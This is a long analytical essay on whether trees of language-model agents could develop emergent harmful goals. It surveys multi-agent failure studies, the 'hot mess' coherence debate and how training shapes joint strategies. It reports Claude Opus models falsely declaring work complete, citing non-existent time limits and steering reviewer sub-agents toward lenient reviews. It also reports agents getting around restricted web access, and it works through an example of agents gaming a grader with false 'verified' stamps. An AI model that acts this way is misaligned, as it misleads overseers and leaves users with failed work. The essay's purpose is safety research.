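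The sub-agents helped on some long projects and did harm on short ones. With them, the share of tasks Claude Code solved rose from 7.1% to 21.4% on the longest set but fell from 83% to 59% on a standard set of small repairs. Annotators read all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available and found at least one of 28 failure patterns in 650 of them. The most common pattern was starting so many sub-agents that the budget ran out, followed by stopping sub-agents too early and then by agents overwriting one another's finished work.

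In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent sensibly divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents, but it assumed they had two hours and made no plan for running out of time. It waited for all 20 to report. Only two did before the deadline stopped the other 18, and the main agent never assembled or tested the program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

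*OrchestraBench* (2026) tests how errors spread through a chain of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through linked arithmetic problems containing planted faults, with 30 runs for each kind of fault. When a tool broke, Claude did the calculation itself and recovered every time. When the fault was misleading context, conflicting answers from sub-agents or a step taken too early, it never recovered, and the error spread to every later stage. Retrying did not help while the fault remained. The error always came back by the same route, so its persistence across attempts does not by itself show goal pursuit, though it can look like it.

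### What the researchers were looking for

None of these studies looked for an emergent goal. Wang and Recursive Language Models measured accuracy, time and cost, and used individual runs to explain the scores. Cemri and colleagues defined a failure as a run that misses its task objectives, and Li and colleagues asked their annotators about coordination. Neither of the two lists of failures includes a goal that a system hid or kept returning to.

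A hidden goal could still have caused failures that MAST records under other names. MAST has entries for withholding information, drifting away from the task and acting against one's own stated reasoning, and the last of these accounts for 13.2% of the failures. The call tree from earlier that keeps recommending one supplier might leave out a rival's lower price in one run, which an annotator would record as withheld information. In another run it might abandon a cost comparison halfway through, which would be recorded as drift from the task. Both labels would be correct, but somebody would have to compare many runs to notice that they favoured the same supplier, and the annotators labelled each run separately. If the tree also produced a decent summary every time, it would have met its objectives, and its runs would not have counted as failures.

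The experts who built MAST also had little time. Each spent a little over 20 hours on the 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. Even if no two experts read the same run, each must have covered about five lines a second, so they can only have skimmed. The o1 model had no such limit, but it was asked to match runs to the 14 definitions, so it had nowhere to record a goal that fitted none of them.

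MAST is some evidence against emergent goals that are both blatant and common. The experts were free to write down anything they saw, and they would probably have noticed an agent that repeatedly sabotaged other agents for some unrelated goal. It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because people compiling lists of failures can miss even frequent ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early list that left out the failures that dominated the project's own records.

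Li and colleagues had a better chance of noticing something the tree had added, because their annotators compared each run with one in which the same agent did the same task alone. A goal that appeared only with sub-agents might have shown up as a difference between the two runs. But the annotators were explaining failures of teamwork, and 412 of the runs received no label.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, came closest to a real search for emergent goal pursuit. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents powered by 2026 models interacted, often on behalf of different people or firms, as when a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's. Software did much of the labelling, and people checked the labels that mattered most. One of their four categories of failure is conduct, which includes false claims, collusion and breaking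 out of restrictions.

False claims were hard to interpret. An agent working on an antitrust case wrote that nobody had provided an expert's report, but another agent had the report and the first agent had never contacted it. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider can't tell such a mistake from deliberate deception without the logs of what each agent did. An annotator who has only the conversation could therefore label a lie as an oversight.

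The experimenters did see some agents look for a way past the rules when they could not finish a task within them. For instance, some agents with restricted web access reached the web through another service. This comes close to passing the behavioural test for goal pursuit, but the goal was the task the agents had received, so it wasn't emergent. This suggests that researchers can recognise such persistence if they know which routes they have closed and record what the agents try.

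Collusion is the one relevant behaviour that researchers looked for and did not see arise by itself. When the prompts encouraged buyers to collude, some models did so in almost every market, while others consistently refused. Without that encouragement, no model colluded. This absence is more informative because the encouraged runs show that the researchers could detect collusion. Whether agents colluded depended on the model and hardly at all on the market's setup, which suggests that the agents were already disposed to collude or refuse. Still, these buyers had separate employers and a market to exploit. The copies in HCH share one set of values and have no rival to cheat, so a goal that emerged among them might look nothing like collusion.

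## Does failing incoherently rule out pursuing a goal?

Most of the failures in the previous section were incoherent. Models discarded finished answers, repeated work and ran out of time. This seems to suggest that the systems have no hidden agenda, since a system with a goal should fail more consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models' errors are and found that they become less so the longer the models work. They took this as a reason to expect accidents from advanced AI more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

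### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task at least 30 times and compared the results. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can differ from one attempt to the next. Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around their average. Together they make up the error:

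$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent part.

Suppose two systems each write the same program 30 times, and ten tests check every version. The first system always mishandles dates, so it fails the same test every time and passes the other nine. The second also fails one test per attempt, but the failures move around, and each of the ten tests fails in three of the 30 attempts. If $p$ is the share of attempts that fail a particular test, that test contributes $p^2$ to the squared bias and $p(1-p)$ to the variance. Averaging over the ten tests gives:

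| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same test every time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails a different test each time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues liken the first kind of failure to pursuing the wrong goal and the second to an industrial accident. In an example from their blog post on the work, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and there is a meltdown.

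### Longer work, harder questions and larger models

The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and responded to questions about AI safety.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the work across all these tasks. Questions that need long reasoning tend to be hard, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much less consistent. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt, which doesn't look like a settled wish to stay switched on.

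Making more mistakes does not automatically raise error-incoherence. If the second system in the table failed half of its tests at random instead of a tenth, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. But one critic has suggested that long attempts may disagree more often because of the questions, whoever wrote the attempts. Perhaps a short argument can make only one answer look plausible, while a long argument can make several look plausible. Comparing attempts at the same question can't rule this out.

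Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions, and on the easy ones their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the rise was noisy. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family were also less consistent on the hardest questions, but those in Meta's Llama 3 family were not.

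Two other kinds of evidence suggested more clearly that larger or smarter systems are less coherent. In one, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The bigger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. The other was a survey that Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, ran in 2023 for an essay called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Some volunteers ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entries judged smarter were also judged less coherent.

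### What the critics dispute

RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. The measure is a ratio, so it ignores how large the errors are. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

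One of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The ICLR abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", and the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence". The same author said that the study had not examined whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other.

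That admission is important for call trees because a tree can pursue a goal within a single run. Suppose a tree settled on a different supplier each time it ran, then kept steering towards that supplier until the report was finished. Its recommendations would vary widely between runs, but it would still pursue a goal in each one. A defender of the paper argued that such a system would be unstable, since it could easily lose a goal it had chosen at random and choose another. This may be true of one model with a poor memory, but a call tree can keep the goal in text that later calls read.

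RobertM also objects to the claim that larger models are often less coherent, because in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings showed a robust link between greater intelligence and less consistent errors. Those two were a survey of 11 people's opinions and a set of tiny models, the largest of which had about 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), against 32 billion in the largest Qwen3 model. The third setting, full-sized language models, gave mixed results, and these models seem the best guide to what a call tree will do. The revised blog post describes the relationship between size and coherence as inconsistent.

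RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about models that hide their goals from their developers. RobertM says the paper assumes such models don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein answers that they would show up as bias, because they would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of a model that pursues its goal competently during the measurement. But a model that behaved well until it had a better opportunity would add no bias, and one that pursued its goal clumsily could look incoherent.

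### A steady aim with messy results

Suppose a beginner at darts should aim at the treble twenty but aims at the bull's-eye, about 10 centimetres below it. His darts are centred on the bull's-eye but typically land 20 centimetres away from it. In squared centimetres, the squared bias is 100 and the variance is 400, so variance accounts for 80% of his squared error. By this measure he is mostly a hot mess, yet he aims at the same wrong target every time. After some practice, his darts typically land within 5 centimetres of the bull's-eye. The variance is now 25, or 20% of the squared error, and it is easy to see what he is aiming at.

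A spectator who judged the early throws one at a time would have learned very little about his aim. One who averaged 30 of them would have learned much more, because the average would typically fall about 4 centimetres from the bull's-eye. Similarly, the annotators who labelled failed agent runs one by one could have learned very little about whether the agents were pursuing a goal.

The variance also depends on what people choose to score. Suppose the second programming system breaks something in every program so that the customer keeps paying for repairs, and breaks a different thing each time to avoid suspicion. If we score each test separately, its error-incoherence is 0.9, as before. If we score only whether the whole program works, it fails all 30 times and its error-incoherence is 0. A system with no such goal that made one random mistake per program would get the same two figures.

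A consistent error doesn't require a goal either. A model that always recommends the first supplier on an alphabetical list will choose the same firm every time, with no variance, but its preference for that firm will disappear if somebody shuffles the list. Readers discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* raised a similar problem with the survey. One imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. People may rate the oak as coherent because its behaviour is simple and predictable, but it won't pull the lever even when it needs water.

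How much a system's results vary is therefore a separate question from whether it pursues a goal. Measuring variance can still help find a goal, because it requires many runs of the same task, and together those runs may reveal a common direction that a single run would not.

### Models that try to look successful

A model can also be biased in one direction without having a single plan. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes long, difficult jobs that the researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the hard parts, played down problems and reported that they had finished. In one case, Opus 4.5 had to change how a program ran its tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and described this as an "additive approach". The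 existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed.

The researcher tried to stop Opus 4.5 from quitting early. When told to be thorough, the model often ignored the instruction. When given a checklist, it skipped steps. When a second AI reviewed the work and found parts missing, it cited time limits that did not exist. Finally, the researcher set up a program that would not let the model finish until it declared the checklist complete, and it sometimes did so falsely.

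This looks much like goal pursuit, since the model kept finding new ways to reach the same outcome. Redwood Research calls the tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a model tries to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. But the essay attributes much of the behaviour to "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training" and doubts that it reflects a coherent misaligned goal or deliberate sabotage. When the researcher simply asked whether the model had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. This supports the essay's reading, because a model with one overall plan to deceive would probably have lied then too.

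Several learned habits could together produce the whole pattern. The model might have learned to avoid steps that could visibly fail, to give reviewers an excuse, and to end reports confidently. These habits operate in different circumstances, so the details vary from run to run while the reports keep erring in the model's favour. If the habits were persistent enough, they would count as goal pursuit even without a plan behind them.

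The evidence comes mainly from one researcher's experience with unusually demanding jobs, and the researcher writes that it is often unclear whether a failure was misalignment or a lack of ability. The researcher also gave a 70% chance that this exact behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, though similar problems would probably persist in work that is very hard to check.

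Redwood Research suspects that the main cause is training that rewards work for looking good when graders can't easily check it. This fits a warning in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second was negligible in their tasks. But they worry that it would come to dominate in tasks with badly specified objectives as models improved, because better training reduces the other errors but not this one.

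Apparent-success-seeking can spread through a team of agents. Redwood Research reports that models sometimes instructed the sub-agents reviewing their work in ways that led to much gentler reviews. Misleading write-ups also convinced some reviewers that a model had achieved things it hadn't. A whole team could therefore keep reporting success on failed work. The team would inherit this goal from its models, which already oversell their work when they run alone.

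### From one model to a tree

Combining models can make their errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If the components of a tree err independently and the tree pools their answers, its remaining errors will mostly be those the components share.

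A slight preference shared by the calls can become a strong one in this way. Suppose a quirk of training makes each call choose supplier A over an equally good supplier B 55% of the time. Hardly anyone would notice this in a few runs. But a tree that takes a majority vote of 101 independent calls will choose A about 84% of the time, and one with 1,001 calls will choose A more than 99.9% of the time. Running a single call many times would reveal the slight preference behind this, so the tree's preference too is inherited from its calls. It is a bias rather than a goal unless the tree finds new ways to favour A when someone blocks it.

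In long chains of calls, by contrast, variance usually builds up unless something corrects it, and an AI acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. If a scheme needs 20 calls in a row to succeed, and each does so 90% of the time, the whole scheme succeeds only about 12% of the time. Unreliable calls are therefore evidence against a tree carrying out a long plan that a single failure would ruin. They are weaker evidence against an idea evolving as it spreads, because only some of its copies need to survive.

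A call tree might also keep track of a goal better than its components do. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, a critique from March 2026, proposes that many inconsistent errors occur because a model with sound values loses track of its instructions as the text grows. If so, repeating the instructions just before a decision should correct the error. Nobody had yet tested this on the failures in the study. But a call tree does something similar whenever it starts a fresh call with a short statement of the task, and it would restate a harmful goal just as accurately if the request contained one.

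In the 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein, who originated the hot mess theory, considered the related possibility that an organisation's internal rules might let it pursue a goal more coherently than its members could alone. He therefore did not assume that a group must be as incoherent as its members. The survey can't settle whether rules have this effect, because the volunteers disagreed widely about coherence and at least one had trouble comparing organisations with individuals.

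Tests of single models can't show whether a goal could emerge in HCH. HCH also has much less of any protection that incoherence provides, because Hugh can notice when he has lost track of what he was doing and go back over his work. The proposal is useful only if he does so reliably. Language models are becoming more reliable too, so any safety that comes from their incoherence is likely to shrink.

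## Could a shallow tree run by fixed code show the effect at all?

A tree can develop a harmful goal only if its structure leaves room for one, however reliable its components are. The simplest call trees have one or two layers of calls below the first, and programmers decide the calls and their order in advance. In such a tree, a message could still turn a component toward a harmful goal, and harmless questions could still add up to a harmful search, but an idea would have almost no room to evolve.

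Turning a component takes only one message, so it can happen at any depth. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders calls a participant "high bandwidth" if they can read as much of an input as they have time for, and "low bandwidth" if they only ever see short items from a fixed set. Today's components are high bandwidth, so an attack hidden in a long document can reach them whole. In a shallow tree run by fixed code, though, a turned component can only write an answer to its single parent, and can't choose which other components to ask. The tree might also produce such a message by chance, but it has few opportunities. The largest depth-2 run of Ought's recipe contains 31 answers. If one answer in a million carried such a message, as in the earlier estimate for Christiano's limited HCH, we would expect one in about 32,000 such runs.

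Depth 1 is enough for the harmful search in the hospital example. The code could use one call to describe what the director wants, then pass that description to a second call with an instruction to find the policy that scores best. If the code made both calls at once, the second would have no description to optimise. The result would still look less like goal pursuit than it does in HCH, because a fixed program stops when it has finished. If the director banned the long complaints form, the tree would not respond until somebody ran the program again. If the hospital ran it every night, that night's run would find the next-best way to discourage complaints.

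An idea needs repeated copying to evolve, and a single pass through a depth-2 tree allows very little of it. A pattern in the first prompt can travel down two levels and back up two, while one that starts in a bottom call can only travel up two.

### Counting generations

Suppose each component that holds a pattern passes it to $m$ others on average. One copy becomes $m$ copies after one generation, meaning one round of copying, and $m^2$ after two. The expected number after $d$ generations is

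$$m^d.$$

The pattern spreads if $m$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, but the difference takes time to show:

| Average number passed on ($m$) | Expected copies after 2 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.44 | about 9,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | about 0.005 |

After two generations, the two patterns differ by less than one copy on average, and individual runs vary widely. If each copy independently produces a Poisson-distributed number of new copies, the spreading pattern has vanished by then in 43% of runs and the dying one in 59%. Seeing a pattern disappear in one shallow run is therefore almost no evidence of which kind it was. After 50 generations, the dying pattern survives in fewer than one run in 200, while the spreading one survives in 31% of runs, with an average of about 29,000 copies in those runs.

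Repeated runs can partly make up for a shallow tree. Under the same assumptions, an experimenter who planted the pattern in about 60 shallow runs and counted the copies could tell 1.2 from 0.9 with about a 5% chance of error either way. A person reading ordinary logs can't do this without knowing which pattern to count.

The formula also allows each component to pass a pattern to several others, but $m$ can't exceed 1 on the way up the tree, because each answer goes only to its parent. If each parent keeps a pattern 90% of the time, the pattern survives two levels 81% of the time and nine levels 39% of the time.

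Real trees also have a limited number of calls, so a pattern can't have 9,100 copies in a tree with 31 answers. Christiano's design for meta-execution, in which participants pass labels along without opening them, can include a budget of, say, a billion operations for the whole tree. Every action uses one operation, and a participant who asks a question must pass on part of the remaining budget with it. The budget eventually stops growth, but a pattern with $m = 1.2$ that used one operation per copy would take about 100 generations to use up a billion.

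Correction by parents can matter more than either of these. If parents recognise and remove a pattern in one case out of four, an $m$ of 1.2 falls to 0.9, which is the whole difference between the two rows of the table. But correction also favours versions that parents fail to recognise, so $m$ can rise as a pattern changes. Given enough generations, a pattern with $m = 0.9$ makes nine further copies on average before it dies out, compared with 1.7 in two generations. Each copy is a chance for a change that pushes $m$ above 1.

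Depth limits the number of generations only if the tree runs once. Suppose the root of a depth-1 tree, which has a single layer below the root, works in rounds, reading the answers from its sub-calls and quoting them in new questions. Each round can carry a pattern up once and down once, so 25 rounds give it up to 50 generations. A ten-level tree may provide far fewer if each parent writes a fresh, short question without quoting anything. To judge whether an idea could evolve, we therefore need to know how often text gets copied forward, and maximum depth can be a poor guide to that.

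### Who organises the calls

Copying depends largely on the orchestration:

| Design | Who chooses the sub-questions | What survives a call | Where selection could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixes every call | Programmers, though a model may supply the wording | Whatever text the code carries forward | On which parts of that text last |
| The root writes its own delegation | The root, in programs it writes during the run | Answers the root has stored | In the root's choice of what to reuse |
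| Agents start further agents | Any agent that may delegate | Reports, and sometimes memories, messages or saved instructions | Wherever an agent combines reports or reuses saved text |

Zhang and colleagues compared their Recursive Language Model with a system they call a summary agent, which is close to the fully fixed case. The agent reads documents until its context is full, summarises them, and continues from the summary, so the model never decides how to divide the work. In the runs with GPT-5, a smaller model wrote the summaries and GPT-5 gave the final answer.

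This system has almost no tree, but its text can go through many generations of summaries. One test gave it between six and eleven million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of a word). With a context of 272,000 tokens, the size of GPT-5's, reading them all would take at least 22 to 40 rounds. A sentence can't multiply, because each summary has a single successor, but some sentences can last longer than others. A sentence with a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite has about a 10% chance of surviving 22 of them, while one with a 99% chance each time has about an 80% chance. A sentence such as "Important: keep this in every summary" might have that advantage whether or not it was true. Fixed code therefore doesn't prevent selection if it keeps feeding a model's output back in.

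In a Recursive Language Model, the sub-calls retain nothing after they finish, but the root can paste a stored answer into a new question. In the early version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues observed no method of dividing a text more elaborate than cutting it into equal pieces or searching for keywords. When every sub-call gets the same instruction with a different piece of text, a pattern has little chance to pass from one sub-call to the next. The experiments in the early version stopped at depth 1, and those in the May 2026 version went to depth 3.

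According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, the model reads a short description of each available kind of sub-agent and decides when to delegate. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, up to a depth limit. Each normally works in a separate context and returns only a summary.

The open-source assistant OpenClaw allows five levels below the main agent by default, which is also the maximum. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default limit of five active sub-agents for each agent. If every agent filled that quota once, there would be 3,905 of them below the main one, though many jobs will need only one or two levels. Reports move up one level at a time, and each parent combines the reports from below into its own. If a claim from the fifth level reaches the user, five agents in turn have chosen to keep it. This is a small version of the contest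 that Wentworth described for HCH, with models in place of people.

More also persists after a call in these systems. Claude Code's sub-agents can have a memory, resume after they finish and receive further messages. Less obviously, information can persist in the file that defines a sub-agent. A user can ask Claude to write this file, including the instructions that every sub-agent of that kind will read, and Claude Code can then make it available in all the user's projects. If a misleading sentence gets into the file, it will keep reaching new sub-agents until somebody edits it, even if no agent remembers anything.

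### The case for the restricted design

A defender of shallow, fixed trees can accept all this and point out that people don't have to build the more open kinds. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had been picturing advanced AI as a mind that rationally pursues goals, while the AI systems people develop provide services by performing tasks. A service in Drexler's sense has limits that an agent with open-ended goals does not. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines it as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time.

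Drexler didn't think this would make AI weak. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he expected AI systems to become able to automate essentially all human tasks piece by piece, including the narrow technical tasks that make up research and development. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he thought his general picture fitted the new systems quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. If he is right, a society could have very capable AI without building any system that runs indefinitely and chooses its own next task.

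In a related argument, Christiano (2023) concluded in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that, at a fixed level of capability, it is safer to rely more on agents built from language models and less on larger models. These agents break a job into tasks people can understand and connect the parts through text people can read. At every step, the model applies its sense of what a person would approve of, so it can reject an unacceptable sub-plan before the system acts on it. Developers can inspect or change any of the parts, and they can reach a given level of capability with weaker models, which Christiano considers less likely to hide goals of their own.

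Christiano excluded systems in which each call to the model is one of the "cogs in the Turing machine", meaning a part of a computation that the model doesn't understand. Yudkowsky had raised much the same worry about HCH. The worry applies much less to a shallow tree, because one person could read all 31 answers in a run of Ought's recipe and follow how each contributed to the result, whereas nobody could do this for a tree of 1.1 billion copies.

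The case for safety is quite strong for call trees. If the code fixes the calls, a component that adopts a harmful goal can't get others to pursue it. If calls keep no memory and the program soon stops, an idea has no time to evolve. If programmers choose the questions, they can avoid asking one call to describe what someone wants and another to maximise it. On this view, we should expect the clumsy but harmless failures that have been reported, because the design leaves a harmful goal nowhere to form. The reports also give the design modest support, since ordinary use might have exposed an easy route to such a goal that nobody had thought of.

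But if the design blocks the routes to emergent goal pursuit, the same reports can't show that the worry about HCH was mistaken. A laboratory that throws away its bacterial cultures every evening is unlikely to see them become resistant to antibiotics. That is a good reason to throw them away, but it doesn't show that bacteria can't become resistant. Similarly, a tree that gives ideas no time to evolve will look the same whether or not they would evolve in HCH.

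Support for the design is also uneven. It is strongest for evolving ideas, because the structure rules out a long contest. It is weaker for harmful searches, because a depth-1 tree can carry one out if someone writes the wrong two questions into the code.

Forgetting alone would not stop ideas from evolving, because an idea can still travel in the text of questions and answers for as long as the tree keeps running. In weak HCH, where each consultation is separate, participants forget as thoroughly as any sub-call. Christiano built forgetting into meta-execution as well. When a participant answers a question, the system keeps the original copy, who never heard the question, alongside a new copy who remembers it. Shallow trees are therefore reassuring on this point mainly because they have few generations.

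### Pressure to loosen the limits

Users and developers have reasons to give up these restrictions. With GPT-5, the summary agent answered 70% of the questions in a test that required combining facts from a thousand documents, while the Recursive Language Model, which could organise its own work, answered 91%. One reader of Drexler's later essay argued that a person who simply wants more money would value an agent that could pursue that aim in any way it found, with little or no supervision, which bounded services don't offer.

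In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that splitting jobs into readable parts improved performance on almost any task. He expected developers to train models on long, complicated tasks from start to finish, so that more of the planning would happen inside the model. Another reader offered a counterexample, Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent in which a program controls the sequence of calls to a language model. Its developers had shown that removing parts of the program made the agent perform worse. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that people build such elaborate programs because they can't retrain the model, and that a company like OpenAI could train the model instead and need much less code around it.

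Both men were partly right. Splitting up work now helps on some long jobs. On OOLONG, for example, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 56.5 with sub-calls and 36.0 without them. The parts also still communicate in readable text. But much of the fixed control over delegation has gone. Anthropic makes both the model and the program around it, and it lets the model decide when to delegate.

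Christiano didn't expect readable reasoning and decomposition to remain competitive on their own either. In his replies, he proposed using them to improve performance and then training the model on the results, so that it could do more without the extra steps. He also warned that neglecting agents now would leave easy improvements for people to make quickly once the incentives grew. If he was right, the restrictions on today's trees could disappear faster than researchers could study what replaced them.

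Some of these limits have already been removed. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2026), the public code for the method, supports recursive sub-calls, several sub-calls at once, and sessions that keep their history between requests. It also includes tools for training models to work this way. Claude Fast's *Nested subagents*, an independent guide to Claude Code, reported that version 2.1.172 let sub-agents start others while Anthropic's documentation still said in three places that they couldn't. If someone had considered the system safe because of that limit, the update would have removed their reason for doing so.

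Developers often chose these limits for reasons other than safety. Anthropic recommends separate contexts mainly because they keep search results and logs from filling the main conversation, though it also mentions restricting a sub-agent's tools. A developer who separates calls to save space has little reason to keep them separate once sharing more context would improve the work.

Cost and privacy will probably keep some limits in place. Extra layers take time and money, as DeepSeek's slow runs at depth 2 showed. OpenClaw caps the number of active sub-agents to prevent runaway growth, and it restricts which of them can use the owner's private memory. But a long-running agent can stay within these limits and still copy the same sentence hundreds of times, if it keeps starting sub-agents, reading their reports and quoting them to the next batch.

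## What difference does it make how the components were trained?

A call tree that could support a harmful goal may still never develop one, because its components' training did not make the necessary behaviour more common. Developers trained most of the models in the trees described so far separately and connected them afterwards. No model in such a tree was rewarded for what the group achieved, so the group's behaviour can come only from habits the models learned for other reasons.

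In reinforcement learning, each update makes a model's better-rewarded attempts at a task more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, to predict the habits that will spread. In its simplest form, if a habit appears in a share $p$ of attempts, an update changes $p$ by an amount proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}),$$

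where $R_{\text{with}}$ and $R_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards of attempts with and without the habit.

A habit can therefore spread without being rewarded itself, if it tends to accompany something that is. In one experiment, reward depended on the hidden quality of a response, and an unrelated trait was merely more common among the good responses. The trait still spread, and the equation closely matched its rise. But if $p$ is zero, the whole expression is zero, so a habit that never appears can't spread, however much reward it would receive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

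### One strategy under four kinds of training

For a call tree, the crucial question is whose behaviour changes in response to whose success. Developers have four main options:

| Training | What learns | What earns reward | What training can favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components trained alone | Each component, before anyone builds the tree | Its own answers | Habits that pay without a group |
| Orchestrator trained over frozen sub-agents | The orchestrator, the model that hands out the work | The result of the tree | Instructions that get the most from the sub-agents as they are |
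| Sub-agents trained to serve an orchestrator | The sub-agents | How much they help a frozen orchestrator | Text that works well on that orchestrator |
| Whole-tree training | Every component | The result of the tree | Habits that pay only in combination |

(A frozen model is one that training leaves unchanged.)

Suppose a tree writes market reports. One agent finds the figures and another checks them. The grader awards a point if the report arrives on time and contains no figure marked as doubtful, but it can't tell whether the figures are true. The research agent can stamp its figures "verified" without verifying them, and the checking agent can skip any figure with a stamp. Suppose these are the tree's chances of earning the point:

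| | Checks every figure | Skips stamped figures |
|---|---|---|
| Never stamps | 60% | 60% |
| Stamps everything | 50% | 90% |

Stamping alone lowers the score because the checking agent catches the false stamps. Skipping has no effect without stamps. Together they save so much time that the score rises to 90%, even though the report gets worse.

If the developers train each agent alone, the strategy can't spread. They score the research agent on the accuracy of its figures, which a stamp doesn't improve, and the checking agent on the errors it finds, so it loses points when it skips checks.

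Whole-tree training gives the tree's point to both agents. Stamping then pays if the checking agent skips stamped figures in more than a quarter of runs, and skipping pays as soon as there are any stamps. Suppose both habits start in 10% of runs, the agents learn equally fast, and the habits change exactly as the equation predicts. Stamping first falls to about 1% of runs. By then skipping has become common enough to make stamping worthwhile, and both habits take over. If they start in 5% of runs instead, stamping dies out. Rewarding the whole tree makes the joint strategy possible, but whether it spreads depends on what the agents happened to do beforehand. (In real training, a habit that had fallen to 1% could also vanish by chance.)

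The stamping strategy can work without either agent knowing about the other. Giving each call its own context, as in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, would not prevent it, because each agent's reward can depend on text that the agent never reads.

If only the orchestrator is trained, the other agents can't acquire new habits. But the orchestrator can learn to write "skip anything with a stamp" in the checking agent's instructions, if the checking agent tends to obey. The tree might then behave just as it would if the whole tree had been trained, but the strategy would be much easier to find. Running the orchestrator alone would show it writing the instruction, so any goal behind the instruction would be inherited from the orchestrator.

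When only the research agent is trained and the checking agent is frozen, the research agent will learn to stamp figures if the checking agent already skips stamped figures in more than a quarter of runs. Otherwise, it will learn not to stamp them.

Only whole-tree training can build the two halves of the strategy together, each in a different component. Neither half would look very alarming alone. A habit of stamping is still well short of goal pursuit, which would require the two components to find another way past the grader if someone banned stamps. Training might favour goal pursuit too if it regularly blocked old tricks but kept rewarding the score.

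### How developers train their teams

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has described how it trained an orchestrator in its Kimi K2.5 model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, the method is called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. Starting a sub-agent is one of the actions the orchestrator can choose, so it can learn when delegating helps. Moonshot reports swarms of up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and its later K2.6 reaches 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. The survey found no other industrial developer that had explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. It doesn't count Claude Code's ability to delegate as evidence that Anthropic trained Claude this way.

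These numbers describe the size of the swarm and reveal little about the training pressure on each sub-agent. If the sub-agents stay frozen, they are under no more pressure to develop a joint strategy in a swarm of 300 than in a swarm of three.

Zhang and colleagues likewise trained their small recursive model only for the root's role, by having it imitate the root's turns in filtered runs of a much larger model. They left out the calls at the bottom of the tree because any capable model can answer those ordinary requests, and acting as the root is the hard part. The training took only the equivalent of 48 hours on one high-end chip and improved the model substantially. They also used a reinforcement-learning library to train a model for MRCRv2, a test of working with long texts.

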